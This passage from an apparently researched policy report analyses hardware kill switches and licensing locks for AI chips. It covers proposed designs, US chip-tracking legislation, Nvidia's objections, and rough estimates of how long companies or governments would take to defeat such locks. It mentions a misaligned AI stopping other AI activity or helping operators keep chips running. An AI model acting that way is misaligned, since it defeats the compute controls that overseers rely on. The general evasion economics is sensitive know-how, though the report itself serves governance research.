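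The operator could also leave the blocks alone and write software that uses only parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie would have auditors examine the layout to check that several blocks control every route through the chip. Other auditors would take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits, in case someone at the factory had left a way around the lock.

The blocks would take up little room on a chip. Petrie estimates that each would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Sending out the nonces may cause more trouble. Some data centres don't connect their computers to outside networks, and their owners would worry about what other data might leave with the requests. Petrie puts the volume at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes.

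Petrie's design is mainly meant to resist a secret private project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, so even a high cost per chip might not stop it. Petrie treats a government that attacks the chips openly as a harder case, and accepts that it might know of cryptographic weaknesses that nobody else has found. The design exists only on paper, so nobody has tested it against either opponent.

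### A guarded processor around the accelerator

Countries might want an international agreement that limits the size of AI training runs but leaves other uses alone. A lock that can only permit or refuse all use is too crude for this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes hardware that could check such a rule without revealing the developer's secrets to an inspector.

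One proposed design adds two components to the accelerator. A separate guarantee processor checks the accelerator's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure forms a protective casing around both. If a rule limits the total computation in a training run, the guarantee processors on all the accelerators involved count the arithmetic operations and combine their counts over encrypted connections. They can stop the accelerators when the run would exceed the limit.

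In the most robust version, all data entering and leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore block it without relying on anything the accelerator reports about itself. The component that connects an accelerator to its network is already in this position. Petrie and Aarne think an outside company might be able to replace that component with a modified one without the chip maker's help.

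The type of enclosure depends on what a country promises. If it only has to prove past use, it needs a tamper-evident casing, which inspectors can check for marks afterwards. A promise about future use needs stronger protection, because a government that no longer cares about inspectors could open the casing and disconnect the guarantee processor. For this case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before the intruder can bypass the rules or take the keys. Visa's security module also responded when someone opened the lid, but it lost only its keys.

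A false alarm would destroy the chip, which is far worse than one that needlessly cuts a truck's engine power. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, even one false alarm per 1,000 accelerators a year would destroy 100 a year. The designers list rare false alarms and a small effect on reliability among their goals, but give no measured rate of false alarms. As a rough guess, they would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances and 5 per cent if regulations demanded it.

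The controllers can change the rules after the chips are in use. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it. The required signers can differ between updates, and an update can change who must approve the next one. This flexibility is useful because nobody knows what AI developers will be doing in five years. But an operator who obtained enough signing keys could use an update to install a rule that allows everything.

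The device also holds its own secrets, including the keys it uses to prove its identity to other devices. An operator who extracted one of these keys could imitate a compliant machine while a modified accelerator did the computing. The main version of Petrie's security blocks avoids this problem, but the blocks cannot detect what the chip is computing.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, when they expected developers to be building many large data centres. A version that the manufacturer builds into the accelerator is unlikely to meet that date, by their own estimates. They estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. This adds up to 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in December 2026, they would finish between the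 second half of 2030 and late 2034.

Adding the components to finished accelerators would be faster and might be the only option for a country that cannot buy the newest chips. But an operator could remove added components more easily, and someone in the supply chain could set accelerators aside before the components were fitted.

### Renewable licences through a security module

Aarne had already co-written a simpler proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Their design relies on a security module, a protected part of the chip that checks whether the chip has approved firmware and a current licence. The controller renews the licence at intervals but can refuse if the operator breaks the conditions of sale. Without a current licence, the module stops the chip or limits what it can do.

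Chip makers could introduce this design sooner than the other two because many chips already have hardware that checks signed firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which new firmware on existing accelerators occasionally requests authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The manufacturer or regulator could require evidence from auditors before each renewal, so that a simple licence enforced more complicated rules.

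However, the new firmware must first be installed on the chip. Nvidia's revised mining limiter reached only cards that had not yet left the factory, and an operator who wanted to avoid licensing would refuse the update. The manufacturer would also have to make new chips reject every signed firmware version that lacked the licence check, or it would repeat Nvidia's mistake with its trial driver.

A single module also gives the attacker a single target, like the security processor that Gaasedelen attacked in the Xbox One. Security hardware in current AI chips has known weaknesses too. Aarne, Fist and Withers did not claim that it could already withstand an openly hostile operator, and they called for research to harden it. Petrie, who has worked on a firmware version of the lock, proposes spreading the lock across thousands of blocks because the firmware version is exposed to physical attack.

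| | Embedded off-switches | Flexible guarantees | Security module with licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay secret | The private key that signs licences; some variants also keep secrets on the chip | The keys that sign updates, and the keys inside each device | The private keys that sign licences and firmware |
| What an operator would have to alter | Most of the blocks on every chip | The guarantee processor or its connections, without setting off the enclosure | One module or the firmware it checks |
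| Resistance the designers aim for | A covert project with $1 billion, and ideally a government | Large-scale tampering leaves traces or disables the accelerators | Software tampering at first, physical attack only after further research |
| Maturity | Paper design | Paper design, parts of which could use existing components | Much of the hardware exists, but not a public licensing scheme |
| Who holds the signing keys | A national regulator or the members of an agreement | Several parties named in advance | The manufacturer or a regulator |

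### The Chip Security Act and Foster's licensing plan

American lawmakers have so far moved to locate AI chips but not to disable them. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed chips, originally planned a bill with rules for tracking chips after their sale and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which eight lawmakers from both parties introduced in the House in May 2025. That bill covered only location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

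The act is a response to smuggling. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but some legally exported chips have reached Chinese users through other countries. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the act would require chip makers to track their products and tell the government if they suspect a prohibited user has them.

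According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the bill would let makers do this through inspections of data centres, sworn statements from companies, or a signal that the chip sends when it comes online. The signal would be the hardest method to evade. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, also judged it the cheapest.

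The act would create a check on a chip's location, but none of these methods would let the government switch off a chip that it found in the wrong place. A smuggled chip that stopped sending its signal might prompt an investigation, but it would keep working in the meantime.

On 4 December 2026 Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that lawmakers had agreed to attach the act, with two other bills on chip exports to China, to the final version of the annual defence bill. She described the act as instructing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last necessary approval the day before her report. Neither chamber had yet passed the final bill, and its text was not public. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will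 probably become law.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further in 2027, with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, which the chip would have to verify before it could connect. It is not yet clear how often the chip would have to do this. If it checked its licence only when connecting, it could keep working after the controller withdrew approval, as long as the operator never disconnected it. The plan would be a full dead-man switch only if the chip had to renew its licence regularly.

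Foster's prospects have improved. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers, and that lawmakers of both parties want tighter chip controls. Foster told MIT Technology Review that his colleagues had become more supportive since a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. But lawmakers who support tracking chips may not support switching them off.

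Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) mentions technology policy experts who had warned that a location requirement could lead to more intrusive controls on the chips themselves. Foster's plan gives that warning some support. It shows that a vote for the location requirement may make the intrusive controls easier to pass, but not that those controls would be a mistake.

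### Nvidia's argument and its change of position

In an August 2025 post on its website, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia objected that building such functions into chips "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so an attacker who gained control of a shutdown function could do harm far beyond the AI industry.

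Nvidia's main technical point was that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that one flaw cannot bring down a whole system, and the industry fixes flaws when researchers find them. Nvidia argued that a hardwired kill switch would be a permanent flaw that the owner could not remove. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

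Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Nvidia argued that the government backdoor had undermined users' confidence.

In the post, Nvidia objected to hardwired controls but not to optional software that customers install themselves, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. In December 2025 it announced software of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help against smuggling.

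The industry continued to resist compulsory tracking publicly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

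Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers on 30 November 2026, three days before a Senate hearing on the company's compliance with export controls. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the requirement applies to neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. They must supply information about where their chips are, so that US officials can audit it.

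The software is an open-source program that runs on the customer's server, reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, cryptographic checks also confirm that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia has not explained how it will verify a chip's location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed penalties for customers who refuse to cooperate. More than 100,000 chips already use the software. By comparison, the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped.

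Nvidia has therefore dropped its condition that customers should be free to decline tracking, at least for one group of customers. It can enforce the new requirement commercially, for example by refusing further sales, which gives it some of the power that console makers have through online bans. Its position on kill switches has not changed, and the tracking software cannot stop a chip because it only reads data.

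### The designers' reply on security

Petrie's papers address most of the objections in Nvidia's post, though they do not respond to it directly. The objection about secrecy is the easiest to answer, because a declared lock is not a secret backdoor. Petrie and Aarne also want the guarantee processor to be open source, so that outsiders can check it for hidden surveillance or control. The government's keys for the Clipper chip could reveal private messages, whereas the authorizer in Petrie's main design receives only random numbers and its key cannot decrypt anything. The comparison with the Clipper chip fits the guarantee processor better, because that processor needs access to what the accelerator is computing.

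Nvidia's worry about a single point of failure applies mostly to the signing key. Petrie proposes dividing the key among independent parties, so that several must cooperate to issue a licence. Suppose any three of five keyholders can issue one, and a thief has an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each key. The thief's chance of getting at least three is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if there were a single keyholder. Requiring all five would reduce it to 1 in 100,000, but any one keyholder could then stop every chip by refusing to sign or losing their key. If each were independently unavailable 10 per cent of the time, licensing would fail 41 per cent of the time.

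A thief who stole the key to a kill signal could stop other people's machines, as Nvidia feared. With Petrie's dead-man switch, the thief could only issue licences, which keep machines running. That would make the lock useless for control, but it would not switch off a hospital's scanner. An attacker who wanted to switch machines off would have to destroy the keys or interrupt the supply of licences. Petrie's remedies are to keep backup copies of the keys in different places, restrict access to them, and issue licences that last long enough to repair a broken connection. Flexible guarantees are less protected against such an attack, because someone with enough update keys could install a rule that forbids everything.

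Petrie would further limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys. If a million chips came in 20 batches, one theft would release 50,000 of them, five times the number his design is meant to protect. Limiting the release to 10,000 would take at least 100 batches. Each new key would also require changing the circuit, because the manufacturer builds the public key into the silicon. For the same reason, the controller could not replace a stolen key in chips already sold, so the theft would be a class break lasting the rest of their working lives. Nvidia's warning about permanent flaws is right on this point, although this flaw would help operators escape control, not hackers cause a shutdown.

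An error in the blocks could also stop legitimate work. Petrie acknowledges this but says chip makers already manage the same risk in the many other circuits they buy from outside suppliers. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, but the blocks, unlike those circuits, must refuse to work whenever a message from outside fails to arrive.

Neither Petrie nor Aarne can remove the objection behind the parking-brake comparison, because it concerns what the legitimate controller could do, not what a hacker could do. Dividing control among several keyholders makes it harder for one government to switch off another country's chips on a whim. It does not help a buyer who distrusts all the keyholders, and Petrie's paper does not address how they should decide. A foreign customer who could buy a similar chip without the lock would have good reason to do so.

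## How far the record applies to AI chips

After the history of graphics cards, consoles, tractors and trucks, it is tempting to expect the same fate for a shutdown mechanism in an AI chip. The argument runs as follows:

1. Owners with a motive to defeat a hardware lock eventually succeed.
2. The operators of AI chips have the chips in their hands, and a stronger motive than gamers, farmers or truckers had.
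3. Nothing else about AI chips makes up for this.
4. Their shutdown mechanisms would therefore fail within a similar time.

### Whether every lock falls eventually

Most of the locks described so far are well known because somebody defeated them. Few people give conference talks about locks they failed to break, and journalists have little to write about when a lock works. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what share of locks fail.

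Supporters of locks on AI chips have a selection problem too, because they cite mechanisms that are widely used, which is weak evidence that owners can't defeat them. CNAS (2024), the Washington think tank that published the licensing proposal, pointed to iPhones that refuse unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and the many video games that rely on a security chip in the player's computer. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, adds Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. But the iPhone's lock lasted 11 days in Steil's table, miners had fully unlocked most of Nvidia's limited cards within 15 months, and Google has no reason to attack a check it runs for its own protection.

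The known times to defeat also vary too much to forecast how long a shutdown mechanism in an AI chip would last. The RTX 3060's limiter lasted 19 days before its first public defeat, and the Xbox One's lock lasted more than 12 years, over 200 times as long.

It is more useful to compare how long a lock lasts with the working life of the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimated that older accelerators stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The locks on the first Xbox, the Xbox 360, the Wii and the Switch all failed within 13 months, well short of that range. The PlayStation 3's lock lasted 45 months, close to the upper figure, and only the Xbox One's clearly exceeded it. Chips also keep their value after newer ones overtake them. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from October 2026 showing that Nvidia's six-year-old A100 cost more to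 rent than it had in January. An owner could therefore still benefit from defeating a chip's lock even if it took six years.

The evidence supports a narrower premise, that many skilled people with access to a machine and a motive to break its lock usually succeed within a few years. They succeed sooner if the designers did not treat the owner as an attacker. The Xbox One is the main exception, but few people had a strong reason to attack it.

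### What an idle cluster costs

Rental prices give a rough measure of an AI operator's motive to defeat a shutdown mechanism, because an operator whose chips stop either loses the rent or has to rent other chips. At $2 to $3 an hour per chip, an operator with 100,000 idle chips loses $4.8 million to $7.2 million a day. That price range fits Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for one, although providers advertised a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

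The newer B200 costs much more to rent, though estimates differ. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, gives figures for August from the data company Silicon Data. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the list price of Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips. The highest figure comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

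| Chip and type of price | Price per hour | Daily loss on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100, actual transactions, October | $2.74 | $6.6 million |
| H100, median advertised price, October | $3.53 | $8.5 million |
| B200, Silicon Data, August | $5.50–$5.80 | $13.2–13.9 million |
| B200, Nebius, from 1 October | $8.50 | $20.4 million |
| B200, implied market price, 28 November | $9.52 | $22.8 million |

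Owners save electricity when chips sit idle, but this hardly changes the result. If each chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner saves 16 cents per chip per hour.

At the November price, a B200 earns about $228 a day. Unlocking a graphics card in May 2022 added roughly one dollar a day. The condition for when defeat pays, which compares the gain from using the machines with the costs of developing and applying the defeat, then gives short recovery times. Suppose an operator spends $100 million on developing a defeat for 100,000 chips and faces no penalty:

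| Cost of applying the defeat to each chip | Days to recover the cost, H100 at $2.74 | Days to recover the cost, B200 at $9.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in a pure class break | 15 | 4 |
| $1,000 | 30 | 9 |
| $20,000 | 319 | 92 |

If development cost $1 billion, ten times as much, the class break would still pay for itself in 44 days on the B200. Raising the cost per chip is more effective, but at these prices even $20,000 per chip gives the controller only about three months. Designers also have to decide how much protection a chip needs years before anyone rents it, and rents can rise in the meantime. According to Asianet Newsable, B200 rents rose by 120 per cent between January and October 2026.

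However, the operator loses this money only if the controller stops the chips. An AI company whose licence arrives every week gains nothing by unlocking its chips and risks a penalty, whereas a gamer could gain from a modchip on the day he bought the console. Smugglers' customers would gain from unlocking, because a controller that knew where their chips were would refuse the licence from the start. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a shadow economy worth billions, with vendors openly selling restricted H100s at a market in Shenzhen.

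Many AI developers rent chips from a cloud company, so they would need that company's help to attack the hardware. The premise that users have both the access and the motive to defeat a lock therefore holds for a government with its own data centres and for a buyer of smuggled chips. It holds for a licensed commercial operator only after a shutdown, or when the operator has reason to expect one.

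### Advantages for the controller

AI chips are far more concentrated than game consoles, which were spread across tens of millions of homes that manufacturers could not inspect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that only a handful of organisations work at the frontier of AI and typically train their systems on more than 100,000 H100s. At 2 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips need 200 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from the electricity company.

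The advantage may shrink. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with the largest ones. If it can, an operator could divide a cluster among many buildings unknown to inspectors.

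AI operators also depend on very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so an operator that broke the lock on its current chips could lose access to the next generation. The Polish railway likewise kept ordering diagnoses from Newag while its contractor was getting around Newag's lock. A company that plans to keep buying chips might accept months of lost rent rather than risk being cut off. That risk doesn't apply to buyers that export controls already shut out.

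This dependence won't last forever either. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated sometime between about 2032 and 2036. The most demanding locks would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy, so they might arrive just as manufacturers outside the controllers' reach begin to sell chips without them.

Makers of expensive chips can spend more on protecting each one. One per cent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator would pay for $300 of protection, which is as much as a whole console might cost. A console maker that already loses money on each machine could never spend that much on the lock.

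### Advantages for the operator

Governments and large companies have far more money than any group of console hackers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A $1 billion project to defeat a lock would cost $500 per chip if spread over 2 million chips.

A large operator can also fund the research by itself and keep the result secret, so the dates when locks were publicly defeated are a poor guide to what governments can do. An owner of 100,000 identical chips can destroy 500 of them in experiments and lose only 0.5% of its cluster.

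CNAS (2024) warned that the protection in commercial chips is not typically designed to resist attacks by their owners. A RAND report, quoted by Ansari, found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features to protect customers who share a data centre from one another.

AI systems are also getting better at finding flaws. By 2026 the leading ones could find errors in large programs and turn some of them into working attacks, and developers restricted access to their most capable models partly for that reason. These systems are most useful against firmware and logical errors in a licence check, because a program can search for such flaws without physical access to a chip. Disturbing a chip's voltage still requires a laboratory. A lock's designers can use the same systems to find errors before production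 begins. They can't change the circuit after that, so attackers can try the same circuit again every year with better tools.

Attackers could also target the licensing system itself. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the open question of how to protect an off switch against human hackers and against a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) that shuts off other AI activities. An AI system could therefore threaten the mechanism either by helping an operator keep chips running or by stopping chips that ought to run.

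Inspections and the risk that suppliers will refuse to sell to it give a commercial company reasons not to defeat a shutdown mechanism. These deterrents are much weaker for a government that has its own laboratories and does not expect to buy more chips from allies of whoever controls the mechanism.

### The preparation clock and the holding clock

The argument also treats the life of a lock as one period, from the first sale to the first defeat. An emergency shutdown involves two periods. The first starts when the operator buys a chip and can begin to study the lock. The second starts when the controller stops the chips. After that, the lock needs to hold for only a limited time, perhaps three months while governments negotiate or inspectors reach the sites.

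The two are related by simple arithmetic:

H = max(0, P − a) + A

Here H is the time the lock holds after it trips, P is the time needed to develop a defeat, a is the time the operator has already spent developing it, and A is the time needed to apply it to the chips. Suppose development takes 24 months and application takes one. If the operator starts on the day of the shutdown, its chips are idle for 25 months. If it started 18 months earlier, they are idle for seven months, and if it started 30 months earlier, for only one. The lock is equally strong in all three cases, but in the last it would not hold long enough for a controller who needed the chips idle for three months.

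The times to defeat for consoles measure how long hackers took to prepare a way around the locks. The PlayStation 3 took 45 months to defeat, but hackers would not necessarily have needed 45 months if Sony had suddenly switched off every console in 2010. The Polish trains and the stolen Ukrainian machinery are better evidence of how long a shutdown lasts, because their operators were apparently unprepared. The locks on the trains held for two months after specialists began work, and those on the machinery apparently held for at least some weeks.

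Operators of AI chips would know about a declared lock from the start and could practise defeating it in advance. In Petrie's design, a chip's usage allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so an operator can lock a spare chip by unplugging it and withholding its licences, then practise on it without waiting for the controller to order a shutdown.

Whether preparation is worth the money depends on how likely the operator thinks a shutdown is. At the November price, a three-month stop would cost the owner of 100,000 B200s about $2.06 billion. A $100 million project that could prevent the entire loss would be worth starting if the chance of such a stop exceeded 5 per cent. With H100s, the threshold would be 17 per cent. Penalties raise these thresholds only if the controller has a good chance of discovering research on a few chips in a private laboratory.

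The controller can undo some of an operator's preparation by changing the lock in each new generation of chips. An operator who has spent three years on the old lock must then start on the new one, although some of the tools and experience will carry over. The older chips remain as vulnerable as before.

### How false trips start preparation early

An operator whose chips have never shut down by mistake may think a shutdown too unlikely to prepare for. If a failed licence server or faulty sensor then stops the chips, the operator learns how disruptive a shutdown is and has a reason to work on defeating the mechanism, even if it doesn't intend to break any rules.

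A $100 million project to defeat the shutdown mechanism would pay for itself if the operator expected false stops to cost more than that over the working life of the chips, even if the controller never ordered a real shutdown. On a cluster of 100,000 B200s, false stops would cost $22.8 million a day and reach $100 million after 4.4 days. Two one-day false stops a year would cost about $183 million over four years.

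A company's engineers could sincerely see the bypass as a reliability measure, as many truckers did when they deleted their emissions controls. But it would also keep the chips running in an emergency that required shutting them down. Most licensed companies would probably complain before trying a bypass, and their complaints could weaken the lock without any attack. They might ask for licences that last months instead of days, or for an end to the requirement, as truckers' complaints about derates helped produce the proposed repeal.

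Longer licences would also delay a real shutdown, so compensation may be a better remedy. If the controller paid about $228 for each day it stopped a B200 by mistake, the operator would have little reason to build a bypass for reliability, and the controller would have a strong reason to keep its servers working.

### Commercial, non-state and state adversaries

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, objects to classing chips simply as tamper-proof or not, and he divides adversaries into three tiers. He reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware and rated each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He placed hardware off-switches between the two, as needing further research and development. The ratings are his own reading of published work, so he may have missed progress inside chip companies or intelligence agencies.

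Commercial companies want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Ansari expects them mostly to modify weakly protected firmware, disguise what their chips are computing or exploit errors in the licence check. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can handle these attacks in principle, although a manufacturer can undo the protection by mistake, as Nvidia did with its signed trial driver.

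Well-funded groups outside government, working in countries that tolerate them, could also attack the chip physically. Ansari thinks they could disturb its voltage or measure its power use to extract secrets, because the tools can be bought. He doubts that Petrie's blocks of 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against both attacks. His objection is strong for voltage disturbances, which could corrupt the check itself, but weaker for power measurements, because Petrie's main design stores only a public key and has no secret to reveal.

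Governments can open a chip and edit its circuits, but Ansari argues that it would be "economically implausible" to edit thousands of chips one by one. At current rents, they would be limited more by the number of machines than by money. Suppose one specialist with one ion-beam machine could unlock a chip in a week for $4,000 in wages. Renting out a B200 would earn that back in 18 days, but 100 machines would need about 19 years to unlock 100,000 chips. They could unlock 1,000 chips in ten weeks, which might be enough for a small but dangerous project. Ansari is more worried that a government could plant a hidden way around the lock while a chip is being designed or made, because every chip from that production run would then have it.

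He concludes that hardware does not need to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups and ensures that a government that attacks its own chips leaves evidence. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material. He rates physical inspection as already deployable, but notes that it is labour-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring.

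Sampling would reduce the inspectors' work. If an operator has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and inspectors can recognise every altered one, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the operator has altered only ten chips in order to study them, the chance falls to 3 per cent. To detect this kind of preparation, inspectors would need a complete inventory so that they could ask where the ten missing chips went, but smuggled chips would not be in the inventory.

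Tamper evidence also works only against an operator that still cares about being caught. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Inspection is most useful against covert attacks before an emergency, when it can expose preparations. Once a government openly defies the controller, the lock itself must resist attack.

### Heim's cautions

Lennart Heim has long argued for governing AI through computing power, but he has been cautious about using the chips themselves to enforce the rules. In a 2024 paper, Girish Sastry, Heim and others called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven" (quoted in Ansari). The designs have become more detailed since then but remain on paper, so the description still fits.

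According to the same paper, developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of performance. A lock can therefore become much less useful even if it still works as designed. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, it will take 12,500 in three years, so an operator would have to unlock, smuggle or hide only an eighth as many.

Heim has also warned, with Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and entrench existing power. This objection is mainly about whether a lock is desirable, but it also bears on how long one would hold, because controls that people regard as illegitimate are more likely to attract attackers and lose political support. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a remote shutdown that a few chip-producing states control. He notes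 that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

### Rough holding times

The ranges in the table below are this report's judgement, and no source has measured them. Each range runs from the day an operator starts serious work on the lock to the day it can run most of its 100,000 chips. If the operator starts before the shutdown, the chips are out of use for that much less time. The ranges assume that the operator knows about the lock and has no stolen signing key.

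The estimates for firmware licences start from the consoles and Nvidia's limiter because they all relied on signed software that a single error could undermine. For the two designs that add new hardware, the closest precedent is the Xbox One, whose designers also treated the owner as the attacker. The Xbox One's twelve years is too long an estimate for a well-paid team with an urgent motive, so the ranges for these two designs are shorter. The estimates for governments are the least reliable because no government's attack on a comparable lock is public. An independent attempt to defeat a manufactured prototype would be better evidence than any of the cases in the table.

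| Lock | Operator | Rough holding time | Case behind the range | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill signal | Anyone who expects it | Hours to days | A one-line fix disabled Bitmain's shut-off code | Surprise, which may have added weeks for the stolen Ukrainian machinery |
| Licence in firmware | Commercial company | 1–4 years | Nvidia's revised limiter (11 months) and the PlayStation 3 (45 months) | A published bypass could cut it to days; fear of losing chip supply could extend it |
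| Licence in firmware | Covert private project | 3–18 months | The Polish trains (2 months), the Xbox 360 and the Switch (about a year each) | Better protection against voltage disturbances |
| Licence in firmware | Government | 1–12 months | None; the private range, shortened for larger teams | Inspections that expose preparation |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Covert private project | 1–5 years | The Xbox One, shortened because one processor is a single target | Stolen update keys, or a way to open the enclosure without triggering it |
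| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Government | 6 months–3 years | None; the private range, shortened | Tests of the enclosure by a national laboratory |
| Embedded off-switches | Covert private project | 2–10 years | The Xbox One, shortened for stronger motives | An error that all the blocks share could cut it to days |
| Embedded off-switches | Government | 1–6 years | None; the private range, shortened | A hidden way around the blocks, added during manufacture, would reduce it to almost nothing |
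| Either of the two hardware designs | Commercial company | Probably the working life of the chip | The Xbox One, plus the company's dependence on its supplier | Frequent false trips, or a defeat that someone else sells |
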